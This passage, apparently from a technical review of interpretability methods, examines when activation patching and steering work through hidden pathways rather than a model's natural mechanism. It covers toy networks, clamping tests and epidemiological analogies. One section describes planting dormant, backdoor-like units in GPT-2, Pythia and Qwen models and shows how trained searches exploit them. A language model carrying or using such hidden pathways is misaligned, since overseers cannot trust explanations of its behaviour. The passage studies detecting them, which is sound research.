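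After more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the network moves unusual states towards natural regions. That would fit Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's report that activation plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. However, a natural growth rate doesn't prove that the state has become natural, and some experiments removed nearly all of the surrounding text.

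Even if the correction is real, it makes divergence harmless only for some claims. The layers that shrink a synthetic activation seldom do this to a natural one, so the experiment would be a poor guide to how those layers normally work. The state may also end up in a different natural region from the one it started in. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found separate regions for refusing and complying, and pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

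### A network with a silent unit

Grant and colleagues show how a hidden pathway can produce the expected answer in a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network adds up the three units and chooses class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural states, which I will call A1, A2, B1 and B2. Subtracting the average class-B state from the average class-A state gives the steering vector

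δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
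| Average of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding δ changes both class-B states to class A, so a researcher who recorded only the class would count two successes. But B1 + δ succeeds entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. B2 + δ succeeds through unit 1, the same unit that puts A1 in class A. Both inputs are unnatural, but for B2 + δ the divergence disappears one layer later, where all three units have exactly the same values as they do for A1. Any layer that receives only these values would respond identically to B2 + δ and A1.

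Grant and colleagues write that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating the silent unit. By the arithmetic above, this is true of B1 but not of B2.

### Projecting the state back

They suggest checking for a hidden pathway by moving the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the class-A states. In their example, the patched state then no longer counts as class A, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the original effect.

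Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2, with points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0). For each patched state, the nearest point on the segment is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The projection therefore removes the effect for B2 as well, even though a natural unit produced it. The midpoint is also the average class-A state, and it scores 0, so the network would not classify it as A. The convex hull of natural states can therefore contain a state that the network assigns to another class.

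Unit 1 fires when t is above 0.5 and unit 2 fires when t is below 0.5, so the midpoint is the only point on the segment where neither unit fires. But a patch built from class averages moves the state to that midpoint. If an effect disappears after projection, it may be because the projected state is a poor example of its class.

Grant and colleagues also propose an algorithm that isolates the part of the patched state that projection removes, adds it to a set of natural states, and classifies the divergence as harmful if any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. For B1 + δ, the removed part is (0, 0, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the four natural states changes the score by up to 0.5. For B2 + δ, it is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), and the score changes by up to 0.25. With any tolerance below 0.25, the algorithm classifies both as harmful, because h₄ also feeds unit 1. In this network, it works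 better to compare the ReLU units that fire after the intervention with those that fire on natural inputs, a simpler method that Grant and colleagues also suggest.

### Changes that appear only in another context

An intervention can look harmless in the contexts a researcher tests and still change the output elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They illustrate it by adding a third class and a number c that depends on the context:

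- Score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- Score for B = 0.25
- Score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. For B1 + δ, the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and c − 0.5, so the network chooses A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is higher. On natural states unit 3 is zero, so C can win only when c exceeds 1.25. If a researcher tests the patch only at c = 0.5, it appears to turn B into A. At c = 1 it turns B into C, although no natural state would produce C in that context. B2 + δ doesn't have this problem, because its units match those of A1.

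Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report any divergence outside the null-space and to try the intervention in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does both. Its patch replaces a state with the one the network would have if two influences added up. The patch hardly changed the first token's probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.003, compared with 0.236 for the study's main effect. The paper notes that a small change in behaviour can't rule out dormant divergence, so it also reports the displacement of the states. When it scales the patch beyond its intended size, it interprets only the order of the results.

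### Planting pathways in language models

In a trained model, researchers don't know which interventions use a hidden pathway, so they can't tell how well a test detects such a pathway. Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting their own hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion).

The experiments used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention changes the residual stream at the noun or the last token, and it succeeds if the model gives the source prompt's answer.

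Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP layer at the last token:

unit = ReLU(u·x − b),

where u is a direction and b is slightly higher than u·x ever gets on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. An intervention can activate it by pushing the later state past b. Each modified model has 24 such units. Half of them respond to overshooting along directions in which natural states vary a lot, and the rest respond to directions in which natural states hardly vary.

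Liu and Chen built four families of pathway:

| Family | Where the planted signal goes | Does any neuron leave its natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly towards an answer or another token | Yes |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a large effect on the answer | Yes |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, with a limit on each | No, only the combination of values is unnatural |

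To test whether an intervention depended on a planted pathway, the study repeated it with the planted pathways switched off. An intervention is a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the predicted answer but the answer flips when the pathways are off. The full study covered 928 configurations of model, task, site, pathway and random seed, with 1,405,500 interventions.

These pathways are hidden only relative to the benchmark prompts. Other text might activate them, so the results depend on which prompts the benchmark uses.

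### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, measures how much of an answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. It needs only the model and a set of natural prompts:

1. Run the natural prompts and group them by the model's answer.
2. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, at the last token, record the range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile within each group.
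3. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference.
4. Run it again, but clamp each later neuron to its range for that answer. A value above the range becomes the top of the range, and a value below it becomes the bottom. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of earlier ones.
5. Subtract the new margin in favour of the answer from the old one, and divide by the median margin on natural prompts. If clamping strengthens the answer, the result is zero.

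Suppose an intervention makes the model favour "she" by 5 logits, but after clamping the model favours "he" by 1. The lost margin is 6, so if the median natural margin is 4, the contribution is 6/4 = 1.5. If clamping only reduces the margin from 5 to 4.8, the contribution is 0.2/4 = 0.05, and the answer hardly depends on out-of-range activity.

The same idea distinguishes the two patched states in Grant and colleagues' network. Unit 3 is always zero on class-A inputs, so clamping it reduces the score of B1 + δ from 0.5 to 0. In B2 + δ, every unit is already within its class-A range, so clamping leaves the score at 0.25.

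If a change has no effect on later layers, there is no effect for clamping to remove. Liu and Chen confirmed this on a small synthetic network, setting each measure's threshold so that it caught 90% of pernicious cases. At those thresholds, three distance measures at the site wrongly flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless null-space changes. Grant and colleagues' algorithm flagged 4%, and the clamping test flagged none.

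### Which tests found the planted pathways

Liu and Chen tested how well each measure picked out wrong-mechanism successes among all successful interventions in the language models. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models. "Visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Measure | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
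|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local-PCA distance at the site | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.86 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers, without clamping | 0.57–0.90 | 0.35–0.48 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.56–0.91 |
| Clamping test | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection onto nearby natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

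On the gender task, the two distances at the site scored from 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

The distances did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions. For visible pathways, local-PCA distance then identified interventions dominated by a planted pathway with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. But researchers base claims about mechanisms on successful interventions, and among those a short distance was falsely reassuring.

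For visible pathways, the clamping test scored 0.82 to 1.00 across both tasks. It also beat a measure of how unusual the later activity was, because unusual activity doesn't always affect the answer. A stricter version, which switched off only neurons that are almost never active, scored 0.51 to 0.77 on the hijack and distributed families. Looking for rarely active neurons is therefore not enough when a pathway runs through neurons that ordinary prompts also use.

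There are reasons to discount these high scores somewhat. For the silent family, clamping switches off the planted units, which is nearly how Liu and Chen decided which successes were wrong, so they treat the visible families as a sanity check. The scores were also lower, at 0.68 to 0.77, when they pooled the GPT-2 gender configurations instead of averaging them. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the clamping test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

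### When every neuron stays in range

An example from Grant and colleagues shows why the in-range family is harder. Let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄,

and suppose h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs, so that they cancel. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1) with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) with y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. The patch has reproduced the second input's output exactly, although h₂ has no net effect on natural inputs. Every value is within its natural range, so clamping each one separately would change nothing.

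Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks. The in-range pathways that Liu and Chen planted don't require it, but in them, too, only the combination of values is unnatural. The clamping test scored 0.39 to 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on agreement and 0.54 on gender.

Liu and Chen improved on this by first projecting each later layer's activity onto a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural examples with the same answer. Scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the two Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. They stayed near chance on gender for GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48). Few of Qwen's gender configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score, but no other measure was reliable there either.

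### Trained searches prefer the easier route

Planted pathways matter most when a method searches for whatever changes the answer. Liu and Chen ran DAS on the modified models and measured the share of its successes in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin. They also ran a version that could not use the 32 directions in which the site varied most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. The table covers the visible families.

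| Model | DAS, gender | DAS, agreement | Restricted DAS, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | about 100% |

On the gender task, training mostly found the planted route even though the model's own mechanism was still available. Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in their three-unit network, but here switching the pathway off shows directly that the answer depended on it. The researcher could not have determined which route training had found from high interchange intervention accuracy alone.

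The restricted search should fail if the excluded directions contain all of the genuine signal. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. On the agreement task, only 20% to 51% of its successes in the Pythia models ran through planted pathways, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the 32 excluded directions.

Training a direction on an unmodified model doesn't prevent a swap from working through a hidden pathway if the researcher later makes the swap larger than normal. Liu and Chen took directions from unmodified models and applied them to the modified ones at 0.2 to 4 times the normal size. For gender, planted pathways of the visible kinds dominated in 31% to 77% of the successful swaps.

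In GPT-2, they then added a penalty to DAS training. Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss pulls the swapped state itself towards natural states, but this penalty acts on later layers. It rises as their MLP activity moves away from the directions in which it varies on natural prompts with the intended answer. These are the results for visible pathways on the gender task:

| Search | Success without the penalty | Share through planted pathways | Success with the penalty | Share through planted pathways |
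|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94–98% | 98.5–100% | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted DAS | 34.5–66% | 100% | 17–41% | 92–100% |

Ordinary DAS lost 6 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the pathway family, and almost stopped using the planted pathways. The restricted search could not reach the main natural route, so the penalty could reduce its use of the planted route but left it without a good alternative. Liu and Chen advise against trusting restricted searches even with the penalty. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2, with interventions at one layer, so it may work less well in larger models.

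### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often real models contain similar ones. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models, and also tested three of them on the IOI task. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than one median natural margin.

They flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any combination of model and task for whole-state patches, difference-of-means vectors, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. They flagged none in Qwen2.5-7B. Distance from natural states at the site had little relation to the result; average rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.21.

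These low rates don't settle Makelov and colleagues' dispute with the developers of DAS. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions than inside an MLP layer. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but they consider the experimental evidence weak and don't regard the directions as illusions.

Restricted searches gave more mixed results. Liu and Chen ran a search in Pythia-6.9B that excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the direction DAS had already found. The search still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and they flagged none of its 2,232 successes. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal occupies more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues' account would predict.

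Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On agreement, Liu and Chen flagged 49 of 154 successes when they excluded one direction of high variation and 47 of 155 when they excluded four, about 30% each time. On gender, they flagged 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, respectively. All of these cases came from interventions on the last token at layer 20 that pushed normally active neurons, not dormant ones, outside their usual range. Whole-state patches at the same site produced no flags, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes.

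Liu and Chen call these directions "candidates" because there is no planted pathway they could switch off to check them. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity if other components compensate, as they sometimes do after ablation. Still, a researcher who found such a direction in Qwen would have good reason to examine it before describing it as part of the model's natural mechanism.

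Liu and Chen tested what the flag could miss by applying it to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that ran through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that ran through in-range pathways. The near absence of flags in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against out-of-range activity in the neurons tested. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and only every second layer in the two largest models, so it could miss a pathway through attention.

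A lack of flags is almost no evidence against in-range pathways. In Pythia-6.9B on the gender task, the flag detected only 1 of 346 wrong-mechanism successes that used planted in-range pathways. The restricted search that excluded one direction of high variation had 780 successes on that task. If all of them had used in-range pathways as hard to detect as the planted ones, we would expect about two flags, with roughly a 10% chance of seeing none.

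## Trimming, reweighting and bounding when overlap is poor

When some intervened states are far from natural ones, a researcher has to decide how to handle those cases. Epidemiologists face a similar decision about people who could not have received a treatment. They can drop these people, give them less weight, predict their outcomes, study a milder change in treatment, or report every answer the data allow. Each method suggests a counterpart for patching, but these counterparts are proposals, because statisticians developed the methods for data about people, not neural networks.

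### Trimming by propensity score

Trimming keeps only people whose propensity score e, the probability of treatment given their covariates, lies between α and 1 − α. The estimand becomes

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α].

In the study of 1,000 people, e is 0.5 for everyone under 60 and 0 for everyone older. Trimming therefore removes the older people, and the estimated 10-point fall in risk applies only to people under 60.

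Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, choose α to make the estimate as precise as possible. Dropping people shrinks the sample, but people with extreme scores add a lot of noise. If outcomes are equally variable in every group, the best cut-off satisfies

1 / (α(1 − α)) = 2 × the average of 1 / (e(1 − e)) among the people who remain.

*Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) gives a rule of thumb of dropping everyone with a score outside 0.1 to 0.9, which is a good approximation for a wide range of score distributions.

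Trimming can change the population drastically. In a well-known dataset on job training, the 2006 method drops 2,363 of 2,675 people, because most of the untreated people were very different from the trainees. Crump and colleagues don't argue that the remaining 12% are of special interest, and they recommend reporting estimates for both the full and trimmed populations. Their rule doesn't use outcomes, so a researcher can't use it to pick the most pleasing result. But Matsouaka and Zhou (2020) warn in *Causal inference in absence of positivity* that thresholds vary widely in practice, which leaves room for cherry-picking.

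Trimming can bias estimates of the effect in the original population. *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) studies estimators that combine a model of treatment with a model of the outcome and normally need only one of them to be right. In simulations with a wrong outcome model, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time without trimming, but only 34% of the time with a trimming threshold of 0.10. The paper corrects for this bias by estimating what the dropped cases would have contributed.

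For patching, a researcher could drop every prompt pair whose patched state lies beyond a distance cut-off, such as the distance within which 95% of held-out natural states fall. The claim would then apply only to the remaining pairs.

### Capping weights and overlap weights

Weighting methods need at least a few treated people in every group. Suppose 20 of the 400 older people had received the treatment, and 40% of those 20 had heart attacks, the same rate as among untreated older people. The effect is then zero for the older group and −10 percentage points for the younger one.

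Inverse probability weighting gives each treated person a weight of 1/e and each untreated person a weight of 1/(1 − e). A treated older person gets a weight of 20, compared with 2 for a treated younger person. One more heart attack among the 20 treated older people would raise the estimated treated risk for the whole population by 2 points. Ma and colleagues describe a real case in which two people with weights of about 31 and 98 made retirement saving accounts appear to reduce people's assets by $13,042. With trimming and the correction, the estimate changed to a gain of $8,864.

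Truncation caps the largest weights. Overlap weights give treated people a weight of 1 − e and untreated people a weight of e, so each covariate pattern counts in proportion to e(1 − e). The table compares these methods, assuming that outcomes are equally variable in every group and that the weights in each treatment group add up to 100%.

| Method | Older people's share of the weight | Effect, in percentage points | Variance (uncapped = 100%) |
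|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | 40% | −6.0 | 100% |
| The same, capped at 10 | 25% of treated, 40% of untreated | −10.5 | 61% |
| Overlap weights | 11% | −8.9 | 55% |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 0% | −10.0 | 62% |

Capping the weights gives an estimated effect larger than the effect in either age group. The cap reduces older people's share of the treated group but not of the untreated group, so part of the difference in risk between the two groups comes from age.

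Overlap weights keep the ages balanced and need no threshold. Matsouaka and Zhou describe the target population as people for whom doctors would be unsure which treatment is better. That group is sensible to study, but it is a weighted mixture, so nobody can list its members. If no older person had received the treatment, as in the original table, overlap weights would give older people no weight and match trimming.

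A version for patching could use a classifier that distinguishes intervened states from natural ones. If the classifier gives a patched state probability p of being intervened, the pair gets a weight of 1 − p, so a pair with p = 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with p = 0.99. But the classifier may also detect harmless differences, and pairs would lose weight for no good reason.

Truncation matters less for patching, where each pair normally counts once, unless the researcher reweights the remaining pairs to represent the dropped ones. If only 10 of 310 pairs with long prompts gave near-natural states, each of the 10 would have to count 31 times. Capping that weight would leave long prompts under-represented.

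### Predicting the missing outcomes

In the original table, a researcher can extend the 10-point fall to all 1,000 people by assuming the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, let uncertainty grow with distance from the data. Their model is

Y = μ(X) + Δ(X)A + noise,

where μ(X) is the average outcome without treatment for people with covariates X, and Δ(X) is the treatment's effect on them. Before seeing any data, the model assumes that Δ is about zero, give or take η, and that similar people have similar effects. With one treated person and one untreated person at distance d, and μ held fixed, the variance of the estimated effect for the untreated person is

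η² × [1 − η² / (η² + σ²) × exp(−(d/l)²)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise and l sets how quickly effects can change with the covariates. If η is 10 points and σ is 5, the standard deviation is 4.5 points at d = 0, 8.4 at d = l and 9.9 at d = 2l.

Far from the data, the estimate is the starting assumption of no effect, give or take 10 points. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method for practical violations of positivity but consider trimming or weighting better suited to structural ones.

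The equivalent for patching would be to use properties such as prompt length to predict how often patches would have succeeded on the dropped pairs if their states had been natural. The prediction would be reliable only if the dropped pairs resemble the remaining ones in every other respect that affects whether patches succeed.

### Shifting only as far as the data allow

Some questions go beyond the data because they ask about too large a change. A modified treatment policy sets each person's new treatment according to the one they actually received. Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, give the example of shortening lung operations by 15 minutes if they last more than an hour:

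d(a) = a − 15 if a > 60, and d(a) = a otherwise.

Taking 15 minutes off every operation would make the shortest ones shorter than any in the data. For a policy that changes treatment a to d(a), positivity requires only that if some patients with a given history had a, others with that history could have had d(a).

*Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) compares two options for people near the edge of support, which are to drop them or to taper the shift so that they receive a smaller one. Dropping them narrows the population, while tapering covers everyone but makes the policy harder to explain. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) replaces unsupported doses with nearby supported ones and reports a "non-overlap ratio" that summarises how serious the lack of support is.

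A patch could work in the same way, with

h′ = h + t(h_source − h),

where t is the largest value up to 1 that keeps the state within the distance cut-off. For steering, suppose an activation ranges from 0 to 10 on natural prompts and the researcher wants to add 4. A value of 3 becomes 7, but a value of 8 becomes only 10. The result is the effect of adding up to 4, so the report should include the average shift and the share of prompts that received all of it. A partial patch may not change the answer even if the component matters, which makes the logit difference a better outcome than the success rate.

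The distance check for a patch should cover the combined state, because each activation can stay within its own range while the combination falls outside the data. The same problem arises in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026), where the treatment is exposure to seven classes of pesticide. Five of them are strongly correlated, with pairwise correlations of 0.70 to 0.88, so lowering one while leaving the others alone can produce a combination that nobody in the data experienced.

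A researcher can also adapt the intervention to each prompt. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) gives the example of a rule that assigns 5 g of a drug to women and 3 g to men. The data then need women who took 5 g and men who took 3 g, but not the reverse. For patching, this might mean choosing a source prompt with the same length and grammar as the base prompt. Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss, which trains swaps to produce states close to natural ones, also changes the intervention instead of the set of prompts.

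### Bounds on the original question

Bounding keeps both the original population and the original treatment. In the original table, the older group's risk with treatment must lie between 0% and 100%. The overall risk if all 1,000 people were treated is therefore between 6% and 46%. If none were treated, it would be 28%, so treatment could lower the risk by as much as 22 percentage points or raise it by as much as 18.

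Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, give the general formula for outcomes between 0 and 1:

- lower bound = ψ − Pr(e ≥ 1 − c)
- upper bound = ψ + Pr(e ≤ c)

Here c is the trimming threshold, and ψ is the effect with every missing average set to zero. In the table, c = 0, ψ is 6% − 28% = −22 points, and 40% of people have a score of 0. The distance between the bounds equals the share of people without overlap, and more data from the same population would not reduce it.

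These bounds can exclude zero if the group without overlap is small enough. With the risks in the table, they do so whenever older people make up less than a seventh of the population. If older people made up 10% instead of 40%, for example, the effect would lie between −13 and −3 points.

An assumption about how quickly the outcome can change gives narrower bounds. Koo and colleagues start from the nearest point with adequate data and allow the average outcome to differ from the value there by at most

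L × distance.

Suppose the treated risk is 10% at every age up to 59, and people in the older group are on average 10 years older than 59. If the risk can't change by more than L = 2 points per year, the older group's treated risk is at most 30%, and treatment lowers the population's risk by at least 10 points. The bounds include zero only if L is 4.5 or more. The researcher has to choose L, since the table has no data on treated people over 60.

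Alternatively, a researcher can ask how different the missing group would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) write the total effect as an average of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of the population. In this example, the total effect is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × the effect on older people. This is zero only if the treatment raises older people's risk by 15 points, which a doctor may be able to rule out.

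Researchers can observe the output of a patched network, so they don't need a limit on slopes to bound it, but the limit could serve as a test. The researcher would estimate the steepest slope among natural states and flag any patch whose effect is too large for that slope. In the earlier example, networks A and B both have a logit difference of 2 at the edge of the natural range and a slope of 1 inside it. If the slope stays within that limit, moving the activation two units past the edge could give anything from 0 to 4. Network A gives 0 and network B gives 2, so both pass and the test doesn't distinguish them. A sudden drop to −6 would fail, so the test could reveal an abrupt pathway.

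### A thousand prompt pairs

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher patches one component on 1,000 prompt pairs and counts a success whenever the model gives the source prompt's answer.

| Patched state | Pairs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Near natural support | 700 | 280 (40%) |
| Far from natural support | 300 | 285 (95%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 565 (56.5%) |

For an effect claim, 56.5% is the right figure, because the patch changed the answer on 565 pairs and trimming would only discard valid results.

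For a natural-mechanism claim, we want the share of pairs on which the component supplies the answer as it would on ordinary prompts. Trimming gives 40%, but only for the 700 pairs near natural support. If results on the other 300 provide no evidence about the natural mechanism, the component could supply the answer that way on none or all of them. The share for all 1,000 pairs then lies between 28% (280/1,000) and 58% (580/1,000).

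This range assumes that each success among the 700 pairs comes from the natural mechanism, and that each failure means the component doesn't supply the answer on that pair. Lin and Liu list part of this, pathway exclusivity, among the assumptions of patching. If 28 of the 280 successes came from a hidden pathway, the range would be 25.2% to 55.2%. Failures can also be misleading, for example if another component compensates for the patched one.

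For the mechanism to work on most pairs, it would have to work on more than 220 of the 300 distant ones, or over 73%, compared with 40% of the nearby ones. This is possible, but the researcher would have to explain why the mechanism is so much more reliable on distant pairs.

Prompt length might help to predict the missing rate. Suppose that 300 of the 700 nearby pairs have short prompts and 60% of them succeed, while the other 400 have long prompts and 25% of them succeed. If all 300 distant pairs have long prompts, we would predict 75 natural-mechanism successes among them. The overall rate would then be 35.5%, lower than the trimmed rate of 40% because trimming removed only long prompts.

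The main difference from epidemiology is that the researcher observes every outcome. The researcher knows that the patch succeeded on 285 of the 300 distant pairs, but not whether those successes represent the network's ordinary behaviour. The distant patches may have activated a hidden pathway, or the prompts in those pairs may differ more, so that even the natural mechanism would change the answer more often.

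The researcher can also run more experiments on the same prompts. Suppose that new source prompts produce near-natural states for 200 of the 300 base prompts, and 90 of those patches succeed. This brings the total to 370 informative successes and leaves 100 cases unresolved, so the range narrows to 37% to 47%. The claim would then be about 1,000 base prompts, each with a suitable source, rather than the original pairs.

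Trimming alone is also harder to justify here because the dropped pairs consist of ordinary prompts that the network can process. Matsouaka and Zhou argue that the effect of breastfeeding on babies whose mothers cannot breastfeed is irrelevant, so a study loses little by excluding those babies. But whether the component supplies the answer on the dropped prompts is still a meaningful question, even if this patch can't answer it. Reporting the bounds alongside the trimmed rate makes clear that this question remains open.

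### The choice of cut-off

The distance cut-off affects both the trimmed rate and the bounds. Here is how the same experiment might look at several cut-offs:

| Pairs within the cut-off | Success rate among them | Range for all 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36% | 18–68% |
| 700 | 40% | 28–58% |
| 850 | 49% | 42–57% |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Susmann and colleagues can safely report the narrowest range because their confidence intervals account for trying several thresholds. Under their assumptions, the bounds are valid at every threshold, and keeping people who rarely receive one treatment only makes the estimate noisier. In a patching study, however, a looser cut-off narrows the range by treating more distant states as informative, which they may not be. A researcher should therefore fix the main cut-off before looking at the effects and report results for the others as a sensitivity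 check.

### Describing the dropped pairs

Readers can't tell where a trimmed result applies unless they know which cases were removed. Sometimes those cases are easy to identify. Yang and Ding (2017), in *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores*, give the example of a chemotherapy that patients with stage I breast cancer never receive. Researchers redefine the population as patients with stages II to IV, whom any doctor can identify.

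Analysts can trim a sample by keeping only people with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, object that trimming on the score doesn't reveal what kinds of people were excluded. Their method repeatedly splits the population on the covariate that differs most between treated and untreated people. It then excludes any final group with poor overlap, so the excluded people can be described by their characteristics.

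For patching, the splits should use properties of the prompts, such as length, grammar or the country of the landmark, because readers can't interpret a region of activation space. The researcher might then report that most of the 300 dropped pairs had landmark names of different lengths. That would limit the claim to pairs whose landmark names have equal length and suggest a better way to choose pairs. If no property of the prompts predicts which pairs are distant, the researcher should say so and include a random sample of the dropped pairs.

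### When distance keeps the wrong pairs

Even a well-described trimmed sample can contain the wrong cases, because Liu and Chen found that a success through a hidden pathway can lie closer to natural states than a genuine one. Suppose 100 of the 565 successes in our example come from a hidden pathway, and 80 of those are among the nearby pairs. Trimming then raises the hidden pathway's share of successes from 18% to 29%. Trimming may also discard distant states whose divergence is harmless.

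A researcher could therefore apply Liu and Chen's clamping test on both sides of the cut-off. The test limits later neurons to their natural ranges. Dropping every pair that fails would create a new bias, because only pairs counted as successes can fail. A better option would be to keep those pairs in the total and treat their results as unknown.

Suppose that 40 of the 280 nearby successes disappear under clamping, while 100 of the 285 distant ones survive. Counting the survivors as genuine gives 340 successes. The 420 nearby failures remain failures, and the other 240 pairs are unknown. The natural-mechanism rate then lies between 34% and 58%. This range still assumes that no surviving success came from an in-range pathway, and clamping often misses such pathways.

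## Which published findings hold up

Three published findings show how much these problems matter. They concern where GPT models recall facts, how GPT-2 Small completes the Mary-and-John sentences, and when Gemma 3 computes its confidence in an answer. In each case, either other researchers changed the intervention or the original researchers measured how far it moved the activations, so we can compare the original claim with what the evidence now supports.

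### Factual recall in middle layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) argued that GPT models recall facts in their middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject's name. In this account, when the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", the MLPs at the end of "Needle" add information about the landmark to the residual stream, and attention heads in later layers copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle".

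Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They corrupt the original prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer), rather than using a second prompt. The model then usually stops giving the original answer, and they test which activations from the clean run restore it.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

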